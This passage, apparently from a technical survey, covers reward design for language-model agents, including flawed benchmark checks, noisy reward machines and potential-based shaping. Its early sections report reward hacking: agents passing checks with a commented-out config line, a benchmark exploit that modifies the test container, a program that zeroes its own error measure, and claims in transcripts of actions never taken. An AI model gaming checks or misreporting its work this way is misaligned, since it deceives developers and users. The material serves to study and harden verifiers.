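Checks written for benchmarks often become training rewards, so their faults matter for training too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a sound benchmark. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The agent that avoided machine learning violates this condition. The second is outcome validity, which means that the check passes if and only if the agent has succeeded. An empty backup file that passes the check violates this condition.

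Even carefully reviewed benchmarks have such faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of SWE-bench. In a review of 1,699 tasks, 93 developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that passed this review, but a year later, auditors found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong patches. In another audit, an exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official checks ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output.

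Many faulty checks look for a sign of the work instead of its effect. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a task in which a service must not start until a disk is available. The check searched a configuration file for a certain line, and the agent added the line as a comment, which has no effect. In another task, the agent wrote a disk-monitoring script that based its reports on file names such as "failing_hdd" rather than on the diagnostic data.

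False negatives may be more common than false positives, or just easier to notice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects found in a programming benchmark's checks while it was being built. Of these, 24 were false negatives and only two were false positives, but people are more likely to notice when a correct program fails than when a wrong one passes. In one serious false positive, a fluid-simulation task gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and set its own error measure to zero.

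Checks that rely on the transcript are especially easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. They therefore tell the models that write their checks to compare the environment before and after the attempt wherever possible. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark with 150 tasks that require the agent to take an action. Its checks grade the agent's changes from the transcript, and none reads them back from the medical records, even though one of the tools reports changes that it never makes.

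A check can read the environment state and still pass an incorrect run. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested two benchmarks by editing correct runs. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request payment from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests passed an edited run that sent one request twice, because they checked that each coworker had received a request but didn't count the requests. The fault affected all three versions of this task and all three versions of a task about a song queue.

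At least three published reinforcement-learning methods train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task. They would give full reward despite the duplicate request, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. Adding one assertion about the count to each task's tests fixed the problem, and the new tests still accepted every correct run.

WorkArena, which uses forms in business software, has a script that detects changes to fields outside the task. The script stores its warning in the web page, so the warning is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the check only after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. The AppWorld tests, however, rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. Abrich chose the edits after reading the benchmarks' code, so these numbers don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

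Developers can test their own checks in a similar way before training. A check should reject the untouched environment, a correct run that stops early, and a correct run with one output corrupted. If a milestone must happen exactly once, the check should also reject a run that repeats the action.

Language models can write the checks too, but not yet reliably. Zhang and colleagues measured how well such checks agreed with the official ones, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Their system scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When the models did deliver a check, most of its errors were rejections of correct solutions.

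### Keeping track of uncertain machine states

When a labelling function is unreliable, the training program can estimate how likely the machine is to be in each state. Even an accurate detector can leave a lot of doubt about rare events. Parac and colleagues, whose work on noisy reward machines averages the potential over possible states, give an example with a coffee machine on 2 of 108 squares. The detector is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there isn't. When it reports coffee, the probability that the agent has really found some is

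(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of handling uncertainty about whether a milestone has been reached. In its main example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite.

- Thresholding treats a label as true if its probability is at least 50%. One square has a 60% estimate but contains only pyrite. When the robot digs there, the machine advances, and the robot heads for the depot with nothing of value.
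- Independent updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot digs at a square with a 30% estimate, its belief that it has gold rises to 30%, then to 51% after a second dig. In general it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, although digging again can't turn pyrite into gold.
- History-based prediction trains a model to estimate the machine state from everything that has happened so far, so the model can learn that repeated readings of one square belong together.

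Li and colleagues tested these methods on the gold task, two grid worlds and a simulated robot task, with eight runs each. Agents that used history-based prediction did about as well as agents with perfect labels. Agents that had memory but no reward machine made little progress.

The other two methods sometimes led to odd behaviour. With thresholding, one agent drove through a red light in reverse because its forward-facing camera couldn't see the light. With independent updating, an agent that had to clean a kitchen often stayed in the entrance hall while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

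History-based prediction must be trained on correct labels, and Li and colleagues used 2,000 labelled episodes for each of the three larger tasks. They also gave all agents correct rewards during training, so only the agent's information about the machine state was wrong. If the reward came from faulty labels too, an agent would have even more reason to dig in the same place.

Parac and colleagues work without correct labels, although their program does know for certain whether an attempt succeeded or failed. They use independent updating and reward the agent according to the change in its beliefs:

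reward = (change in belief in Accept) − (change in belief in Reject)

The program also learns the reward machine itself from noisy attempts. For each attempt, it samples ten label sequences that could be the true one, then looks for a simple machine that explains most of the samples. It can ignore unlikely sequences if fitting them would make the machine too complicated.

Tests of this method used three office tasks and three tasks with moving balls, with detectors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. The agents generally ended up performing as well as agents given a hand-written reward machine, but took longer to learn. The clearest exception was the task of visiting four places in order with 80% detectors, where one difficult set of maps lowered the results. An older method that assumes perfect labels did well on most tasks when the detectors made no errors, but much worse when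 they did.

The results are also sensitive to the threshold. On the coffee task with 80% detectors, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but at 0.9 the program rejected every report and couldn't learn a reward machine.

With 80% detectors, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, somewhat worse with four, and much worse with five. Small errors could also accumulate, as they do with first-achievement bonuses. When every detector in the coffee task was noisy, the hand-written machine's belief in success grew a little at each step, which could end the episode too early. This false belief grew more slowly in the learned machine, which did better.

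Independent updating still overestimates progress when the agent repeats a reading. In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent walks into a wall twice without leaving its square, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96%. They saw little effect of this in their experiments, but an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs could learn to exploit it.

In the gold task, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs at a square. For the web service, a similar rule would count a repeated pass as new evidence only if a command has since changed something the check reads. This rule would be too strict for a check whose errors are independent, such as one that reads a health page that is occasionally served from a cache.

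## What is guaranteed when the state is a transcript

Even when every check is correct, the guarantee for potential differences depends on what counts as a state. In a grid world, an agent can return to a square it has left. A language-model agent chooses its commands by reading its transcript, which only grows, so it can never return to an earlier transcript. Calling a reward a potential difference therefore means much less when the states are transcripts than when they are environment states.

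### Every reward is a potential difference on transcripts

Let hₜ be the transcript after t steps. It consists of the previous transcript hₜ₋₁ followed by one command and its output. Deleting the last step gives hₜ₋₁, so each transcript has exactly one predecessor. The possible transcripts from one prompt therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

Now take any reward fₜ that depends on what has happened up to step t, and let the potential be the reward so far:

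Φ(hₜ) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ

With γ = 1, Φ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁) is simply fₜ. This works for every reward, including the flawed scheme that gives one point whenever the number of passing checks rises. (If the reward uses state checks that the agent never sees, the same argument applies to the training program's log, which also only grows.)

| Step | Checks passing | Reward for a rise | Φ(transcript) |
|---|---|---|---|
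| 1. Corrects the configuration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Migrates the database | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Breaks the migration | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Repairs the migration | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5. Fixes the code | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If the repair restores the database exactly, the environment is in the same state after steps 2 and 4. A potential on environment states would have the same value both times, so it could not produce these rewards. A potential on transcripts can be 2 after step 2 and 3 after step 4, because the two transcripts differ.

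With γ below 1, the same construction works if Φ(hₜ) is [Φ(hₜ₋₁) + fₜ]/γ. In a task that never ends, this potential can grow without limit, so the theorem's requirement of a bounded potential does rule out some rewards. There, a bounded potential means the discounted rewards must add up to the same total whatever the agent does, which excludes a reward of one point per rise. In a short episode, the requirement rules out nothing useful because the potential has little time to grow. With γ at 0.99, a point earned on the first of 40 tool calls raises the final potential by only about 1.5.

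The guarantee therefore depends only on the terminal condition. With γ = 1, a step reward is the change in a potential that is zero at the end of every attempt exactly when the reward adds up to the same total c in every complete attempt at a prompt. For such a reward, the potential Φ is the reward so far minus c. A reward of one point per rise fails this test because one attempt can collect 0 points and another 21.

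*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fact to make exploration bonuses safe. It defines Φ as minus the bonus still to come, which makes any bonus a potential difference on every step but the last. Φ doesn't have to be computed in advance, because its difference is the bonus itself. The training program gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. With γ at 0.99, for a bonus of 1 on the first of five steps, the program subtracts about 1.04 on the last.

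The deduction comes late on purpose, because an agent takes a long time to learn that the bonuses are worthless, and until then they guide its exploration. But the agent may also learn that the end of an episode is bad, so a second version subtracts the average bonus at each step. A more general version can take back each bonus at any later step, as long as it takes back the whole bonus exactly once. In GRPO with one score per attempt, the deduction cancels the bonuses before they can affect training.

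Their proof also requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. BEACON's milestone rewards violate this condition because the reward for a command depends on how soon a milestone follows it.

### Loops need something that can recur

A potential prevents an agent from profiting from loops only if its input can return to an earlier value. The results of the four state checks can do so, and so can the state of a reward machine. If Φ depends only on the checks, breaking and repairing the migration earns exactly zero. If Φ also depends on the number of steps taken, its input never repeats, and a potential such as Φ = t gives the agent a point for every idle step.

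This matters most when the developer keeps the terminal potential, as many do in language-agent training. A potential that counts how many of four checks pass can add at most four points to the return, however long the episode lasts. A potential on transcripts has no such limit. A potential based on the list of milestones achieved so far falls in between. The list never shrinks, but repeating a milestone doesn't change it, and the agent can earn at most the milestones' total weight.

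### Learned step rewards as shaping

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, claim that the step rewards in their method, OPRL, act as potential-based shaping and preserve the optimal policies. They train a second language model alongside the agent, using pairs of attempts in which one did better than the other. Training makes the better attempt more probable under the second model, relative to the agent's previous policy. Each action then earns

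β log [probability under the second model / probability under the previous policy]

With β at 0.05, an action to which the second model assigns twice the probability earns about 0.035.

Every reward is a potential difference on transcripts, including these, so the claim depends on their total. According to Liu and colleagues' theorem, the rewards for an attempt add up to R* plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where R* is an unobserved utility that explains which attempts win the comparisons. Policy invariance requires the total to be constant, but it differs between attempts because R* does.

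On one reading, the theorem is right. The step rewards are equivalent to giving R* at the end plus a shaping reward with a constant total, so maximising them is the same as maximising R*. But by the tree argument, any step rewards are a shaped version of their own total, so the theorem's substantive claim is that this total equals R*. That follows from the assumptions about comparisons, not from potential shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "redistribution" for spreading a fixed return over the steps of an attempt, and notes that it needs its own proof of equivalence.

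The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The second model must be the exact optimum of its training objective, although it gets only one training step per round. The probability that the attempt with the higher R* wins a comparison must also depend on the gap in R*. In two of the three test environments, a rule always ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, and no finite gap can make that outcome certain.

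Finally, OPRL normalises each action's reward over all steps in the group and adds the result to the advantage for the whole attempt, instead of adding the rewards up. Liu and colleagues also tested the version closest to the theorem, which adds the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages. Its success rate on WebShop was 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for the full method they recommend and 76.6% with outcome rewards alone. Each figure comes from a single run.

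The method itself seems to work. Averaged over three seeds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it succeeded on 86.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 84.1% with GiGPO and 80.1% with GRPO. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best alternative.

Sokoban also has built-in rewards of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. Apart from a small penalty per step and a reward for finishing, the built-in reward is the change in the number of boxes on targets, a potential that depends only on the current state. In single runs, using these rewards for the step advantages gave 87.5%, compared with 85.9% for outcome rewards alone and 93.0% for the learned rewards. The number of boxes on targets may be a poor guide here because a box on the wrong target can block the others.

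### Potentials on histories and beliefs

The growing transcript is no obstacle to a real guarantee. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove one for potentials on histories under three conditions: Φ is bounded, the shaping reward uses the same discount as the return, and Φ is zero at the end. If the task pays its reward after step H, the value of action a at step t becomes

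Q_shaped(h, a) = γ^(H−t) Q(h, a) − Φ(h)

where h is the transcript before the action and Q(h, a) is the best expected final reward. Neither the factor in front of Q nor Φ(h) depends on the action, so the same commands are best at every transcript. Φ can be a milestone count, a machine state or a judge's score for the whole transcript.

Wu and colleagues also give a condition for step rewards that don't cancel. Suppose every wrong command lowers the best expected final reward by at least some margin. The best commands stay best if the step rewards change the value of each command by less than half that margin. For example, if success earns 1 and every mistake lowers the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points, changes of less than 0.05 leave the best commands unchanged. On long tasks, many mistakes lower the chance of success by much less, so the condition is hard to meet.

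A step reward that depends only on the latest tool output can easily fail. Suppose two transcripts end with the same output, but only one records a backup. If the rewards make the same command best after both, that command is wrong after one of them.

In 2016, Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko extended potentials to beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible environment state given what the agent has seen. They used these potentials when planning a limited number of steps ahead, to provide guidance about rewards beyond that limit. A program that updates beliefs by a fixed rule computes them from the transcript, so a potential on beliefs is a special case of a potential on histories and has the same guarantee when its terminal value is zero. The guarantee holds even if the beliefs are inaccurate. If an agent inflates its belief by repeating a noisy reading, it gets extra reward for a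 while but loses that extra reward when the episode ends.

### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change over time if each step earns

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Φₖ is the version of the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in use when it arrives in s′. The next step subtracts Φₖ₊₁(s′), so the terms still cancel. If the potentials are bounded and the terminal value is fixed, the ranking of all policies stays the same.

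The program must use the same value of Φ for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it. Suppose γ is 1 and an update raises the score of the current state from 0.4 to 0.6. If the program adds 0.4 on arrival and subtracts 0.6 on departure, the update alone lowers the agent's total reward by 0.2. The program can avoid this by scoring each state once and using that number for both steps, or by keeping Φ fixed while it collects a batch of attempts.

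When stored attempts are reused, recomputing only the arrival score with a newer potential breaks the cancellation, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Recomputing both scores with the same version is valid shaping, but the rewards change again with the next version, so the agent learns from a series of different problems. A critic must also keep relearning V − Φ as Φ changes. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and a choice of initial values no longer holds when the potential changes.

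A weaker guarantee covers some bonuses that depend on the entire training history, such as a bonus for the first time any attempt in training reaches a milestone. Lidayan and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the potential is bounded and only increases over training, the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen distance of optimal. If the list of milestones is finite, the first-time bonuses eventually run out, but until then they can favour the wrong behaviour.

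### Potentials that depend on the agent's own output

An agent's own words are part of its transcript, so a fixed function of those words is also a potential function on histories. The guarantee holds if the terminal potential is zero and training sums the rewards. The runs that ended in the Dark Room collapse met neither condition.

The timing of the scoring also matters. If the program scores the transcript after the agent has written a command but before the command has run, the potential depends on the action. With a zeroed terminal potential, the shaping reward from that point on adds up to −Φ(h, a), which favours commands with low scores. Algorithms that learn Q-values can correct for this by adding Φ(h, a) back when choosing an action. Forbes and colleagues report that a later method for turning arbitrary rewards into potentials of this kind had a flaw: its guarantee held only for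 the first action of an episode. For a language agent, the simplest solution is to compute Φ after each tool output, before the agent writes anything else.

Shaping can change how policies rank when the potential is computed from the agent's current parameters. For example, the potential might be the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time, but their estimates at the start are 0.8 and 0.3. With a reward of 1 for success, γ = 1 and a terminal potential of 0, their expected shaped returns are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The policy with the lower estimate therefore ranks higher, even though both succeed equally often.

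A developer who compares models by shaped return would therefore choose wrongly, but adding back the starting potential fixes the comparison. The average policy-gradient update doesn't have this problem if the program treats the computed rewards as fixed numbers. Φ(h) is then an ordinary baseline for the current policy, because its value is set before the next action.

### When the agent reads a shortened transcript

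On long tasks, the agent may see only a summary of its earlier work. The shaping rewards still telescope, because the training program computes Φ from its own records and the intermediate terms cancel for every sequence of events. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this argument for their memoryless grid-world agents. If Φ is zero at the terminal state, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, including policies that forget most of what happened.

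Two attempts may have identical summaries while Φ is 1 in one and 3 in the other. The same command can then get different weights in the two attempts, for reasons the agent can't see. These differences average out over many attempts, but they add noise, and a critic given only the summary can't predict them.

Hiding a reward machine's state does more damage when the task's own reward depends on it. Suppose a command toggles maintenance mode, and the agent must leave it off. If the summary omits how many times the agent has used the command, and no other command shows the current mode, the agent may have to guess. An agent that knows the mode always succeeds, while one that considers both modes equally likely succeeds half the time. Shaping preserves the best policy among those that rely on the summary, but that policy is much worse than one that uses the state.

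Forgetting is easier to recover from under the backup rule, because an agent that doesn't remember whether it made a backup can make another and be sure that one exists. Maintenance mode has no such command, since an agent that doesn't know whether the mode is on still won't know after switching it. Because each switch keeps the two states distinct, maintenance mode is a permutation automaton, the type that Allchin found hardest for trained networks.

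### Whether reward teaches an agent to track the state

In Allchin's hidden-automaton study, the recurrent network receives every symbol that drives the automaton but never the automaton's state. At each step, the network has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise the symbol is random. It gets a reward of 1 only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Allchin tests whether a classifier can decode the state from the network's activations and compares the network's success rate with the best achievable one.

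The table shows results for automata that accept binary numbers divisible by k, averaged over five PPO runs. The last column compares how well the classifier reads the state when the network is also trained to predict the state directly and when it is not.

| k | Success, as a share of the best possible | State information, relative to direct teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
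| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The likely explanation, according to Allchin, is that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. Suppose the network has to end with an even number of ones. A single random symbol later in the sequence makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about the earlier choice unless the network reacts to that symbol. A weaker algorithm than PPO did no better than random play on this task, even with five times as much training.

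Allchin defined a potential Φ on the automaton's state, equal to the best achievable chance of success from that state, and added the potential difference to the reward. With this shaping, the classifier beat the best constant guess on the even-or-odd task by 30 percentage points, compared with at most 20 in the main tests without shaping. Direct teaching gave a margin of 28 points. These results support using potentials on machine states, although in practice developers rarely know the exact chance of success.

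Showing the state, even occasionally, also helped. For k = 5, Allchin added a second symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. With this symbol, success reached 0.90 of the best possible, compared with 0.50 and 0.72 in two sets of runs without it. But a readable state isn't always enough. In a task about recognising sequences that end in 1000, the network achieved only 0.41 of the best possible success, even though the classifier could read the state well.

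High reward usually meant that the network tracked the state. The classifier couldn't reliably read the state for 106 of the randomly generated automata, and the network reached at least 85% of the best possible success rate on only two of those. On most of the others, it performed poorly enough for a developer to notice.

In the preliminary test with language models, Allchin presented the automata as tool calls with arbitrary names and left the rules out of the prompt. The models had to answer with a single token. Allchin fine-tuned models to track counters and also trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. With k = 7, five of six runs briefly came close to the best possible reward and then fell back. On sequences short enough to learn, the classifier could already partly read the state before this training, so the test gives little evidence that the models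 learned to track it from reward. An agent that can write "maintenance mode is on" in its transcript has a much easier task.

### Small automata from agent traces

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports automata with only 7 to 43 states, built from recorded runs in twelve public datasets. These automata could follow nearly every step of new runs and, on the datasets tested, rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. On a customer-service benchmark, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow all the runs of each model. These results seem at first to show that agents need to track very little.

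The automaton is small because of how it is built. A program labels each message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merges all points in the runs that have the same latest activity. The automaton therefore always has one state per activity plus a starting state, however complicated the task. For example, it is in the same state after "search, edit, search" as after the first "search".

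Such an automaton can't enforce the backup rule. If some runs contain "backup, edit, migrate" and others begin with "edit", it will also accept "edit, migrate" without a backup, because each transition appears in some run. It also can't enforce the rule that the agent must run the tests after its last edit, because once the agent reads a file after the tests, the state no longer shows that they ran. Cho and colleagues also try grouping activities by how they relate to success, but the state still depends only on the latest activity.

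The automata are more useful for detecting failed runs, which Cho and colleagues could predict using statistics for each state. On their best dataset, a randomly chosen failed run had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. This shows that patterns of activity carry information about success, but not that the agent keeps track of its milestones or that a reward machine for the task could be as small as the automata.

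### From optimal policies to trained models

Setting the potential to zero at terminal states preserves the difference in expected return between any two policies, so the guarantee also applies to imperfect models. The guarantee doesn't determine which policy training will reach. Since shaping with γ = 1 leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, any benefit or harm comes from practical details such as small batches, inaccurate critics and normalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

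Theory about these effects is limited. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong, which links faster learning to a shorter delay between an action and an informative reward. It also cites a 2022 proof by Gupta and colleagues that certain shaped rewards reduce the number of samples one exploration method needs. Neither result predicts how a language model will respond to a given potential.

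In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the effect of a potential varied between tasks even though the guarantee was the same. With a 5 × 5 window, the shortest-path potential that helped on the lava task lowered average success on the wall task from 0.94 to 0.65, mostly because three agents never learned. The drop was not statistically significant.
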